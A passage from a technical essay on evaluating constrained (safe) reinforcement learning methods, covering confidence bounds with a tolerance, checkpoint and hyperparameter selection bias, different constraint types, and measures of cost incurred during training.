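| Multiplier | Average cost | Standard error | Standard errors above 25 | 95% lower bound | 95% upper bound |
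|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 25.48 | 0.58 | 0.8 | 24.4 | 26.5 |
| Gradient update | 25.52 | 0.18 | 2.9 | 25.2 | 25.8 |
| PID | 30.84 | 0.63 | 9.3 | 29.7 | 32.0 |

The fixed multiplier and the gradient update both exceed the budget by about 2 percent. A significance test would fail the gradient update and pass the fixed multiplier, only because the gradient update's cost varies less from run to run. The test therefore penalises consistency. A method that exceeds the budget is also more likely to pass when it is evaluated on fewer seeds. With three seeds instead of ten, the same average and spread would put the gradient update 1.6 standard errors above the budget, short of the 2.9 needed for significance at this level. With enough seeds, an excess of 0.01 would be significant.

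The gradient update's small spread, a standard deviation of 0.56, is for costs averaged over a long stretch of training. The multiplier's corrections pull this average towards the budget, but the costs of the individual policies in that stretch could vary much more. Anyone planning to deploy the last checkpoint would have to measure its cost separately.

### A tolerance and a confidence bound

A better procedure separates how much violation is acceptable from how sure the evaluator needs to be. Before seeing any results, the evaluator fixes a tolerance τ. They then compute the upper confidence bound on cost,

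U = average cost + t × SE,

where t is 1.83 for ten seeds and one-sided 95 percent confidence. They accept the method if U is at most d + τ and reject it if the corresponding lower bound is above d + τ. In between, the result is undecided, and the evaluator needs more data.

On PointGoal1, with a tolerance of 2.5, the evaluator accepts the fixed multiplier and the gradient update and rejects PID. A tolerance of 1.25 puts the acceptance threshold at 26.25, so the gradient update still passes, but the fixed multiplier is undecided. Consistent results now make a method easier to accept, as they should, and more data makes it easier to accept a method whose true cost is within the tolerance.

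The next table gives the approximate chance that a single policy whose episode cost has a standard deviation of 30 passes under this procedure and under a plain check.

| True cost | Average of 20 episodes at most 25 | Upper bound from 390 episodes at most 25 | Upper bound from 1,560 episodes at most 27.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 77% | 95% | over 99% |
| 22.5 | 65% | 50% | over 99% |
| 25 | 50% | 5% | 95% |
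| 27.5 | 35% | under 1% | 5% |
| 30 | 23% | under 1% | under 1% |

The plain check barely distinguishes 22.5 from 27.5. Without a tolerance, the bound nearly always rejects a policy that is exactly on budget, so methods must stay under budget to pass. With a tolerance of 2.5 and 1,560 episodes, a policy on budget nearly always passes and one that is 10 percent over budget nearly always fails.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies the same logic to acceptance tests for policies that a customer can run but not inspect. An episode fails if the agent doesn't complete its task or if the episode's cost exceeds the budget. The customer accepts the policy only if an upper confidence bound on its failure probability is at or below a preset threshold, such as 5 percent. The Clopper–Pearson bound used here comes from the binomial distribution and is valid for any number of independent episodes.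 At 90 percent confidence and a 5 percent threshold, acceptance requires at least 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one or 105 with two. A policy with a true failure rate of 4 percent needs about 740 episodes to have an even chance of acceptance.

For averages, GS and colleagues use Hoeffding's inequality, which needs only a lower and an upper limit on each episode's total. Because it assumes so little, it can require many episodes to estimate costs precisely. The total cost of a 1,000-step Safety Gym episode can be anywhere from 0 to 1,000, so bringing the 95 percent margin down to 2.5 would take about 240,000 episodes. The figure of 390 assumes that the average is approximately normal and the standard deviation is known. An evaluator who uses it should check that rare, very high-cost episodes don't dominate the result.

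Methods that pass still need to be compared at equal cost, because differences in cost within the tolerance can affect their returns. At PID's slope on PointGoal1, raising cost from 25 to 27.5 adds about 1.8 to return, almost as much as PID's whole lead over the gradient update. A developer who knows the tolerance could also aim for 27.5 from the start, so the evaluator should require every method to train for the same stated budget.

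### Average cost and the share of safe runs

An average over seeds can meet the budget even when some runs exceed it. Keswani and colleagues report that their method, FOCAL, satisfies the constraint on every task they tested, judging by the average over three training runs. On CarGoal2, its average cost was 0.65 times the budget, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs can't be negative, these figures are possible only if one run had a measured cost of about 1.9 times the budget and the other two had costs near zero.

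The largest of three numbers is always at least the average plus the standard deviation divided by √3. Applied to the reported results, this means that on at least four of the 26 tasks, at least one of FOCAL's three runs exceeded the budget. FISOR, the earlier method, passes on Walker2dVelocity with a cost of 0.97 ± 0.59 against a budget of 1, so at least one of its runs was about 30 percent or more over budget. With only 20 episodes per run, some of these excesses could be due to noise between episodes, but the same noise makes the passes uncertain.

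A single seed's cost can be far above the average. In one experiment in *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which selects recorded episodes for offline training, the average cost was 82, but one seed had a cost of 289. In *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026) call their AS-SAC algorithm feasible on PointGoal with a cost of 23.3 ± 11.4 against a budget of 25. If 11.4 is the standard deviation across seeds and the costs are roughly normal, about 44 percent of training runs would exceed the budget.

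Someone who trains once and deploys the result needs to know the share of runs that satisfy the budget, which also depends on the tolerance. If costs are normally distributed across seeds, about 18 percent of the gradient update's runs on PointGoal1 have an average cost of at most 25, compared with 40 percent for the fixed multiplier, so the less consistent method again looks safer without a tolerance. At 27.5, the shares rise to nearly 100 percent for the gradient update and 87 percent for the fixed multiplier.

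A few seeds also give only a rough estimate of the share of runs that satisfy the budget. If three out of three runs satisfy it, the 95 percent lower bound on the true share is only 37 percent, and if ten out of ten do, it is 74 percent.

A plot of the whole distribution shows more than an average does, but readers can infer too much from it. In *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Cen and colleagues (2022) trained with ten seeds and drew box plots of cost over the last 20 percent of training. Three quarters of the values for their own method were below the limit, which they took as a sign that it satisfies the constraint in each state and not just on average. The plot doesn't support that conclusion, because up to a quarter of the values could exceed the limit and the total cost of an episode doesn't show what happened in any one state.

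### Algorithms that can return no solution

Seldonian algorithms build a confidence test into training. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) describes the framework and traces it to earlier work on digital marketing, where the only constraint was that a new policy should, with high probability, perform better than before. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) applies it to the harmfulness of a language model's responses. The guarantee has the form

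Pr(g(alg(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

D is the training data, alg(D) is the policy that the algorithm returns, and g is positive when that policy is unsafe. For a cost budget d, g is J_C − d. The probability is over possible sets of data, so with δ = 0.05, at most one run in 20 may return an unsafe policy.

The algorithm usually splits its data in two. It picks a candidate policy with one part, then uses the other to compute an upper confidence bound on g. If the bound is at most zero, it returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

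An evaluator should therefore judge such an algorithm by how often it returns an unsafe policy, which means running it many times on fresh data and comparing the failure rate with δ. Average cost across runs can hide these failures, since 100 runs could average well below the budget even if 20 of them returned unsafe policies. The evaluator also needs the share of runs that return a policy at all, because an algorithm can avoid returning unsafe policies by always returning "No Solution Found".

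Because of the safety test, these algorithms benefit from leaving slack below the cost budget. With 390 test episodes and a standard deviation of 30, a candidate with a true cost of 24 passes only about 16 percent of the time at a budget of 25, while one with a true cost of 20 passes 95 percent of the time. A Seldonian method that ends at 20 may therefore be as close to the budget as its data allow. Ranking its return directly against that of a method trained to hit 25 on average would penalise it for giving a stronger guarantee.

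### Picking the best checkpoint

Most algorithms have no held-out safety test, and developers often choose a checkpoint using the same measurements they report. Suppose a training run produces ten checkpoints, each with a true cost of 27 against a limit of 25, and the developer measures each over 20 episodes. Each checkpoint has a 38 percent chance of a measured cost of 25 or less, so there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of the ten looks safe, although none is. If the developer chooses a checkpoint that looks safe, its reported cost will be about 20 on average.

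This calculation assumes that the developer picks among the passing checkpoints without regard to their measured cost. Picking the one with the highest return can increase the chance of selecting an unsafe policy that passed only because of measurement noise, since checkpoints with a higher return tend to have a higher true cost.

Checkpoint selection can change published scores noticeably. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), on reinforcement learning for language models, compares choosing the best checkpoint with using the one at a fixed point in training. Choosing the best raised the baselines' average score by 1.98 points and that of the paper's own methods by 1.71. The main results held, but several differences of less than a point reversed.

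A method whose performance fluctuates more during training gains more from being reported at its best evaluation. Milosevic and colleagues trained simulated humanoids to walk and evaluated them about 500 times during training. They reported each method's results from the step at which its gait was closest to human walking on average. On the most complex body, their method scored 62.9 percent and the older method they compared it with scored 64.6 percent. The older method fluctuated more, so some of its lead may come from this way of choosing the step.

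The remedy is to choose a checkpoint with one set of episodes and report its cost from a new set. In the example above, the new measurement would average 27, the true cost. *Credit Where It Matters* does the same with tasks, choosing checkpoints on validation tasks and keeping the benchmark tasks for the final scores. *SafeBranch* (2026), on safety training for embodied agents, selects each method's checkpoint on 32 tasks and reports results on the same 32. Its results on other tasks aren't affected by this selection.

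Evaluating on fresh episodes gives less protection if the developer tests one checkpoint after another at the same confidence level until one passes. With five attempts at 95 percent confidence, the chance of accepting an unsafe policy can approach 25 percent. Testing each candidate at 99 percent confidence keeps the total risk within 5 percent, but raises the number of episodes needed to resolve a gap of 2.5 from 390 to about 780.

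### Equal tuning and the same selection rule

Choosing hyperparameters creates the same bias, which favours whichever method is given more tuning attempts. On PointGoal1, the gradient update's return had a standard deviation of 1.85 across seeds. If a developer tried 20 equally good settings with one run each, the best measured return would be about 3.5 above the average by chance, which is more than the largest gap between the three methods' average returns on that task (1.9).

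New methods often get more tuning than the baselines. *SB-TRPO* (2025), which aims for no violations, runs its baselines with a library's default settings and changes only the cost limit, to zero. It does a light search over its own new parameter, between 0.6 and 0.9, and uses 0.75 for every task. Using a single value limits the advantage, but the paper doesn't tune the baselines for a limit of zero. Liu, Cen and colleagues describe their comparison as fair because every method has networks of the same size. That removes one confounder, but it doesn't equalise the number of settings tried.

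An evaluator should give every method the same number of trials, the same number of seeds per trial and the same rule for picking a winner. *Credit Where It Matters* applies the same selection rule to all methods, so a baseline that deteriorates late in training can still be compared at its earlier best.

In constrained problems, the selection rule also has to specify how to treat cost. Suppose the three policies of the invented Lagrangian cycle, with costs of 15, 25 and 35, lie exactly on the invented frontier, with returns of 18.25, 21.5 and 23.5. Choosing by return alone picks the policy with a cost of 35, while choosing the highest return within a budget of 25 picks the policy with a cost of 25. If developers tuned two identical methods with these two rules, the one tuned by return alone would appear to have a return 2 higher. The selection rule should therefore apply the same budget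 and tolerance as the final evaluation.

### Combining runs and tasks

After selection, the evaluator still has to summarise many runs, often across many tasks. The interquartile mean discards the lowest and highest quarters of the values and averages the rest, so one extreme run has little influence. Milosevic and colleagues use it for both return and cost, pooled over eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, citing *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* by Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021).

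The interquartile mean is sensible for return, but for cost it can discard the runs that matter most. Suppose eight seeds have costs of 15, 18, 20, 21, 22, 23, 80 and 120. The interquartile mean is 21.5, which meets a budget of 25, but the ordinary mean is 39.9 and two of the eight policies are far over budget. Pooling over tasks increases the risk, because the discarded top quarter may include every run on the hardest tasks. An evaluator who uses the interquartile mean for cost should also report the ordinary mean, the share of runs within budget and the worst run.

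Bootstrap intervals show how much a summary depends on the particular seeds used. The evaluator draws a random sample of the same size from the original runs, with replacement, recomputes the summary, and repeats this several thousand times. The interval spans the middle 95 percent of the results. With several tasks, the evaluator should sample separately within each task so that every task keeps its weight.

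Each bootstrap draw should take a run's return and cost together. Runs that exceed the cost limit tend to have higher returns, and drawing returns and costs independently would break that link. With the pairs intact, the evaluator can also repeat the whole comparison in each sample, including the adjustment to equal cost, and count how often one method stays ahead. The bootstrap needs a reasonable number of seeds. Three runs can produce only ten different samples, and resampling can't produce a kind of unsafe run that was absent from the original three.

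## Methods built for different constraints, and cost during training

Many methods aim at different constraints, so comparing them by cost can mislead even when cost is measured precisely. Some try to avoid every unsafe step, and others limit the cost of the worst episodes. Such a method can rank low on a benchmark with an average-cost budget while doing what its designers intended. A trained policy's cost also leaves out the cost incurred during training, which matters if a robot learns in the real world.

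### Five kinds of constraint

Let C be the total cost of a single episode, so that J_C is the average of C. The main kinds of constraint are:

- Expected total cost: the average of C must be at most d.
- Chance constraint: C may exceed d in at most a small share δ of episodes, or Pr(C > d) ≤ δ.
- Conditional value at risk (CVaR): the average of C over the worst share α of episodes must be at most d.
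- Limit at every state: in each state, the expected cost of the policy's next action must be at most a fixed amount.
- Almost-sure safety: the probability of ever incurring a cost must be zero.

The choice of constraint matters because two policies with the same average cost can spread it very differently across episodes. Suppose one policy has a cost of 25 in every episode, while another has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 250 in the tenth.

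| Requirement | Steady policy | Erratic policy |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | 25, passes | 25, passes |
| At most 5% of episodes above 25 | 0%, passes | 10%, fails |
| At most 20% of episodes above 20 | 100%, fails | 10%, passes |
| Worst tenth of episodes averages at most 25 | 25, passes | 250, fails |
| No step costs more than 0.1 | depends on the steps | fails |
| No cost in any episode | fails | fails |

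CVaR favours the steady policy for any share below 100 percent. A chance constraint can favour either policy, depending on where the designer sets the limit. Whether the steady policy meets the limit on single steps depends on how its cost is distributed within the episode. In a 1,000-step episode, it passes if it costs 0.025 on every step, and fails if it is in a hazard for 25 steps at a cost of 1 each. The erratic policy must fail, because a total of 250 over 1,000 steps requires at least one step with a cost of 0.25 or more. Neither policy is almost surely safe, but the erratic one has no cost in 90 percent of its episodes, while the steady one has some cost in every episode.

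Trained agents can resemble either policy. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) reports each trained policy's average cost and its average over the worst half of episodes. For CPO on PointGoal1, these were 42.6 and 85.2. The second figure is exactly twice the first, so the better half of the episodes had no cost. For TRPO-Lagrangian on HopperVelocity, the two figures were 15.1 and 15.2, so the cost hardly varied between episodes.

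### Why zero-violation methods and budget methods fail each other's tests

On the invented frontier from earlier, the safest policy has a cost of 5 and returns 12.5, while the best policy with a cost of 25 returns 21.5. A pass-or-fail ranking would therefore place a method that minimises cost perfectly below a mediocre method that returns 13 at a cost of 25.

The gap can be large because return tends to fall faster as the budget tightens. *CRAX* tested this by training PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered return much more than loosening it from 25 to 35 raised it.

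Setting every method's budget to zero creates the opposite problem. A Lagrangian multiplier falls only when cost is below the budget, which can't happen at a budget of zero. With a step size of 0.05 and an average cost of 2, λ grows by 0.1 at every update, or 100 over 1,000 updates, even if the agent is improving. As *SB-TRPO* points out, the result then depends heavily on the multiplier's starting value. A small value may permit unsafe behaviour, and a large one can make the agent permanently overcautious. The proof of zero duality gap also no longer applies, because it requires a positive Slater constant and no policy can have a cost strictly below zero.

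CPO instead fails because, when no nearby policy meets the budget, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces cost most. With a budget of zero, it may do this for most of training. *SB-TRPO* gives an example with two states. Moving from the first state to the second earns a reward, but one of the two actions in the second state risks a cost. The best policy moves and then picks the harmless action. An untrained agent sometimes picks the harmful one, so moving raises its expected cost, and CPO never makes the agent more likely to move. If the agent starts with a 30 percent chance of moving, its return can never exceed 30 percent of the best possible.

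At each update, SB-TRPO requires only a fixed fraction β of the largest cost reduction available within the trust region, and uses the remaining freedom to raise return. If the current cost is 40 and the lowest cost within the trust region is 36, then β = 0.75 requires a reduction of at least 3. Setting β = 1 gives CPO's behaviour. The SB-TRPO paper proves that, for problems with finitely many states and actions, an idealised version with β below 1 converges to the lowest possible cost and to the highest return available at that cost.

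### How *SB-TRPO* scores a budget of zero

The paper compares SB-TRPO with ten budget methods, all with their limits set to zero, on seven Safety Gymnasium tasks. Each method had five training runs of 20 million steps. Besides average return and cost, the paper reports two measures designed for zero-cost constraints. With N episodes, where episode i has return R_i and cost C_i, they are

safety probability = (number of episodes with C_i = 0)/N

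safe return = (sum of R_i over the episodes with C_i = 0)/N.

Safe return counts an episode with any cost as zero. Here are six of the methods on the harder version of PointGoal, which has more hazards.

| Method | Return | Cost | Safe return | Safety probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 2.4 | 18 | 1.6 | 68% |
| FOCOPS | 6.5 | 88 | 2.2 | 34% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.8 | 42 | 1.3 | 47% |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.11 | 17 | 0.09 | 79% |
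| CPO | −1.5 | 9.3 | −1.3 | 86% |
| C-TRPO | −2.5 | 8.7 | −2.2 | 88% |

The paper's results table uses red for negative returns, italics for safety probabilities below 50 percent, and grey for results that another method beats on both measures. Bold marks the best safe return among methods with a safety probability of at least 50 percent, and the best safety probability among methods with a positive safe return. On this task, SB-TRPO's safe return and TRPO-Lagrangian's safety probability are in bold. FOCOPS has a higher safe return than SB-TRPO but is ineligible for bold because two thirds of its episodes were unsafe.

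SB-TRPO has the best eligible safe return on four of the seven tasks and the best or joint best eligible safety probability on the other three. The claim that it wins on one measure or the other on every task is accurate if ties count as wins. On HopperVelocity, FOCOPS had the same safety probability of 100 percent and a higher safe return, 970 against 860, although both returns varied widely between runs.

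SB-TRPO would still have the best safe return on both PointGoal and CarGoal if the 50 percent cut-off were moved anywhere between about 35 and 66 percent. But a cut-off of 70 percent would exclude it on both tasks.

Safe return also sets its own trade-off between reward and safety, because doubling the return of the safe episodes makes up for halving their number. The paper tested a second version of SB-TRPO, which uses a learned critic. With the same β, this version had a safe return of 5.0 on PointGoal, three times that of the main version, but its safety probability was only 51 percent. On CarGoal, it had a safe return of 5.9 and a safety probability of 40 percent. Negative returns are another problem, because replacing one with zero raises the score. This is why CPO's safe return on PointGoal is higher than its ordinary return.

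SB-TRPO aims for zero cost but didn't reach it. Its average cost of 18 on PointGoal would meet the usual budget of 25, but about 32 percent of its episodes had a cost, so those episodes averaged about 56. This makes the policy closer to the erratic one than to a safe one. None of the methods came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, which the paper attributes partly to sparse cost signals. It recommends additional safeguards when deploying SB-TRPO.

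In the one comparison the results allow at nearly equal cost, SB-TRPO had a return of 2.4 at a cost of 18, while TRPO-Lagrangian had a return of 0.11 at a cost of 17. This is good evidence that SB-TRPO works better with a cost limit of zero, but it doesn't show that SB-TRPO would still be better at a cost of 18 if TRPO-Lagrangian had been trained with a limit of 18.

The paper's test with a limit of 15 suggests that the zero limit explains much of the gap. On PointGoal, C-TRPO's safe return rose from −2.2 to 1.2 and its safety probability fell from 88 to 66 percent, bringing it close to SB-TRPO on both measures. On SwimmerVelocity, however, all four methods tested with the limit of 15 incurred cost in more than 99 percent of their episodes.

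*SB-TRPO* concludes that a positive limit confuses the safety requirement with a training setting that needs different values on different tasks. The objection is fair, but an evaluator can separate the two by tuning each method's training limit and judging every result by its zero-cost episodes.

### A survival method on a cumulative-cost benchmark

Milosevic and colleagues start from constraints that apply at each moment rather than to a total over time. Their simulated humanoids have limits on quantities such as joint torque and the force of the foot on the ground. Exceeding a limit means the gait is deteriorating at that moment, and a gentle step later doesn't offset it.

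Their framework, stochastic decision horizons, gives each step a continuation probability, exp(−λc), where c is the step's cost and λ now sets how severely violations count. The algorithm multiplies the step's reward and all later rewards by this probability. With λ = 0.2, a step with a cost of 1 has a continuation probability of about 0.82, and after five such steps, later rewards count for 37 percent of their value. The simulation itself continues as normal. The corresponding constraint requires the probability of surviving to a random time to be at least ρ.

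Survival and average cost can rank policies differently. If the horizon is a whole episode and λ = 0.01, the steady policy survives with probability exp(−0.25) ≈ 0.78 and the erratic policy with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × exp(−2.5) ≈ 0.91. The erratic policy looks safer by this measure, although both have an average cost of 25. If its bad episodes cost 2,500 instead of 250, its average cost rises to 250 but its survival probability only drops to 0.90, because it was already unlikely to survive a bad episode. Milosevic and colleagues prove that average cost can grow without limit while survival stays the same.

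They also identify a case in which the two constraints are equivalent. Their violation-depth profile measures how much of a policy's discounted time comes after its running cost has reached each level b. If this profile starts at its maximum and decays exponentially at a single rate, then requiring a discounted cost of at most d is equivalent to requiring a survival probability of at least 1/(1 + λd). With λ = 0.2 and d = 25, the minimum survival probability is 1/6.

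To see how far this holds in practice, they ran two algorithms, AS-SAC and VT-MPO, on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks and compared returns only among methods that met the benchmark's cost limit. On average across all tasks, VT-MPO had the best trade-off between return and cost, and both algorithms had much lower costs than unconstrained MPO. Unconstrained policies on the Ant and HalfCheetah tasks came closest to the required profile. CarButton was the clearest mismatch. With λ fixed on that task, AS-SAC either exceeded the limit or lost most of its return. On PointGoal, neither algorithm met the limit after 1 million steps, but AS-SAC did on average after 3 million.

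The benchmark needed two adjustments that make these results harder to interpret. Some of its rewards are negative, and a violation would improve them by shrinking them towards zero, a fault shared by multiplicative scores. Milosevic and colleagues therefore added a constant to the reward during training and reported the original returns.

They also converted the budget d into a limit on each step, d(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, budgets of 25 and 40 become step limits of 0.25 and 0.4. If a step costs either 0 or 1, both limits flag exactly the same steps, so the algorithm gets little information about which budget applies. An average cost just under 25 is then partly a coincidence of λ, the reward constant and the task, and it doesn't show that the algorithm would land just under a different budget. This criticism is much weaker for the humanoids, where the limits do apply at every step.

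### Counting all the cost of training

Two methods can reach the same final return and cost after doing very different amounts of damage during training. Ray and colleagues measure this difference by the cost rate, the average cost per training step. They expect more agents to train directly in the real world, because simulators may not capture complex systems or interactions with people well enough. So they want a measure that covers everything the agent did, not just its behaviour in separate tests. The cost rate does this without requiring a choice of weights.

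The measure is simple, but it also counts cost within the budget, so a method that incurs exactly the cost the designer allowed scores worse than one that hardly moves. It also doesn't show when the cost occurred or whether it came from brief touches or long violations.

### Counting only the excess

*CRAX* measures cumulative violation instead, which counts only cost above the budget. If Ĉ(t) is the policy's measured average episode cost after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, then

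cumulative violation = (1 / (d(T₁ − T₀))) × ∫ max(0, Ĉ(t) − d) dt.

A value of 0.5 means that cost exceeded the budget by half the budget on average over training. Periods under budget don't cancel periods over it. Three invented training runs, with a budget of 25 and 1,000-step episodes, illustrate how this measure differs from the cost rate. The second column gives the average episode cost in each quarter of training.

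| Run | Cost by quarter | Cost rate | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| On budget | 25, 25, 25, 25 | 0.025 | 0 |
| Early spike | 70, 10, 10, 10 | 0.025 | 0.45 |
| Mild excess | 35, 35, 10, 10 | 0.0225 | 0.2 |

The cost rate doesn't distinguish the run that was always on budget from the run with an early spike, and it ranks the run with mild excess first. Cumulative violation ranks the run that was always on budget first.

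Cumulative violation can also miss occasional high costs, because it compares an average with the budget. The erratic policy, with its occasional cost of 250, would score zero throughout. *CRAX* calculates the measure from evaluations of the policy during training, which may miss costs that the agent incurs while exploring. Ray and colleagues specifically wanted to include those costs.

To show how quickly methods learn, *CRAX* pairs cumulative violation with reward efficiency, the average return over the whole of training divided by the best final return on the task. Unlike Safety Gym's scores, this measure leaves out unconstrained PPO. On tasks where staying safe greatly reduces return, dividing by PPO's return would push every constrained method's score towards zero and hide the differences between them. But the best final return can come from a constrained method that broke its budget.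 P3O, for example, ended within budget on only five of the eight easiest tasks. An evaluator could avoid this by taking the best return among methods that met the budget.

*CRAX* applied both measures to four constrained methods on those eight tasks, with ten runs of 500 million steps each. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for its PID version. It also had the highest cumulative violation on every task except PointCircle, and on HumanoidVelocity its average excess was larger than the budget itself. An evaluator who looked only at the benchmark's main results, which cover only final policies, would still recommend P3O, because it had the highest return within budget on eight of 24 combinations of task and difficulty, more than any other method.

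The PID version had a lower cumulative violation than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either exceeded the budget, as expected from its damping terms. On HumanoidVelocity, all the methods except FOCOPS exceeded the budget during training, but all of them finished within it. On two other tasks, no method ever exceeded the budget, and neither did the final policy of unconstrained PPO, so a cumulative violation of zero on those tasks doesn't show that a method enforces the constraint well.

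### The longest run of unsafe steps

Eckel and colleagues argue that a long stay in an unsafe area is more harmful than several brief visits with the same total cost. Brief visits may even be useful, since touching the boundary teaches the agent where it is. Their measure, expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), works as follows:

1. In each episode, find the longest unbroken run of steps with a cost, and divide it by the length of the episode.
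2. In each batch of episodes collected between updates, keep the highest of these values.
3. Divide training into thirds. Within each third, average the highest 10 percent of the batch values.

In a 50-step episode, a longest run of eight steps gives 0.16 and a longest run of three gives 0.06, even if the total costs are equal. Dividing by episode length matters on tasks such as HopperVelocity, where an episode ends early if the robot falls. In the first third of training on HopperVelocity, TRPO-Lagrangian had lower episode costs than SAC-LB, an off-policy method, partly because its episodes were much shorter, but its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

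EMCC can also distinguish between methods with the same cost rate. On the hardest level of Circle2D, a simple navigation task that Eckel and colleagues designed, CPO and WCSAC both had a cost rate of 0.11. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50. CPO touched the edge of the unsafe area, while WCSAC sometimes stayed inside it. Yet CPO's final policy had a cost of 8.3 against a limit of 5, and WCSAC's final policy had almost no cost, so EMCC can't replace the final cost as a measure.

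An agent that has settled on an unsafe route can also have a low EMCC. On the same task, TRPO-Lagrangian learned to drive straight through the unsafe area. The crossing took about nine of the 50 steps, so its EMCC was 0.19, the lowest of the five methods, although its final cost was nearly twice the limit. Because of this problem, Eckel and colleagues recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve. A low, stable EMCC and a constant cost above the limit suggest that the agent has stopped exploring.

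A more serious difficulty is that EMCC depends on the number of episodes in a batch. Suppose that 5 percent of an agent's episodes have a value of 0.5 and the rest have 0.1. With one episode per batch, half of the highest 10 percent of batches have a value of 0.5, and the EMCC is 0.3. With ten episodes per batch, about 40 percent of batches contain at least one episode with a value of 0.5, so the highest 10 percent all have that value and the EMCC is 0.5, even though the agent's behaviour is the same.

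In the experiments, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while the three off-policy methods collected one. EMCC takes the maximum over the episodes in a batch, so larger batches tend to raise it. This makes CPO's lower EMCC on Circle2D more convincing, but it weakens the paper's comparison on PointCircle. There, TRPO-Lagrangian's EMCC in the middle third was 0.77 and SAC-Lagrangian's was 0.26, and some of that gap must come from the difference in batch size (20 episodes instead of one).

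All these figures are averages over three training runs. *CRAX* reports that the 95 percent interval for final returns and costs was about ±40 percent of the average with three runs, compared with ±22 percent with five. Small differences in EMCC are therefore weak evidence that the methods differ.

### Simulation and real equipment

When all training takes place in simulation, safety violations during training hurt nobody, and evaluators should rank methods by their final policies. *SB-TRPO* explicitly assumes this setting. Cumulative violation is then the most useful measure for diagnosis, because it shows whether a method reached its budget smoothly or after exceeding it for a long time. It shouldn't change the ranking, so a method that crashes a simulated robot more often but ends with a better policy should still rank higher.

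When training on real equipment, the main measure should be the total cost, including exploration and any failed runs. The cost rate is suitable only if the methods train for the same number of steps. For example, a method with a cost rate of 0.03 that learns the task in 1 million steps has a total cost of 30,000. One with a rate of 0.01 that needs 10 million steps has a total cost of 100,000. Evaluators should therefore compare the total cost each method incurs before it reaches the same level of performance.

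On real equipment, cumulative violation is the better main measure only when cost below the limit does no harm, as with a motor that can operate indefinitely below its rated temperature. The longest stretch of consecutive unsafe steps is worth adding when harm builds up with uninterrupted exposure, as it does when a motor overheats. An engineer needs that stretch in seconds, because dividing by episode length or averaging over batches would hide a stretch long enough to burn out the motor.
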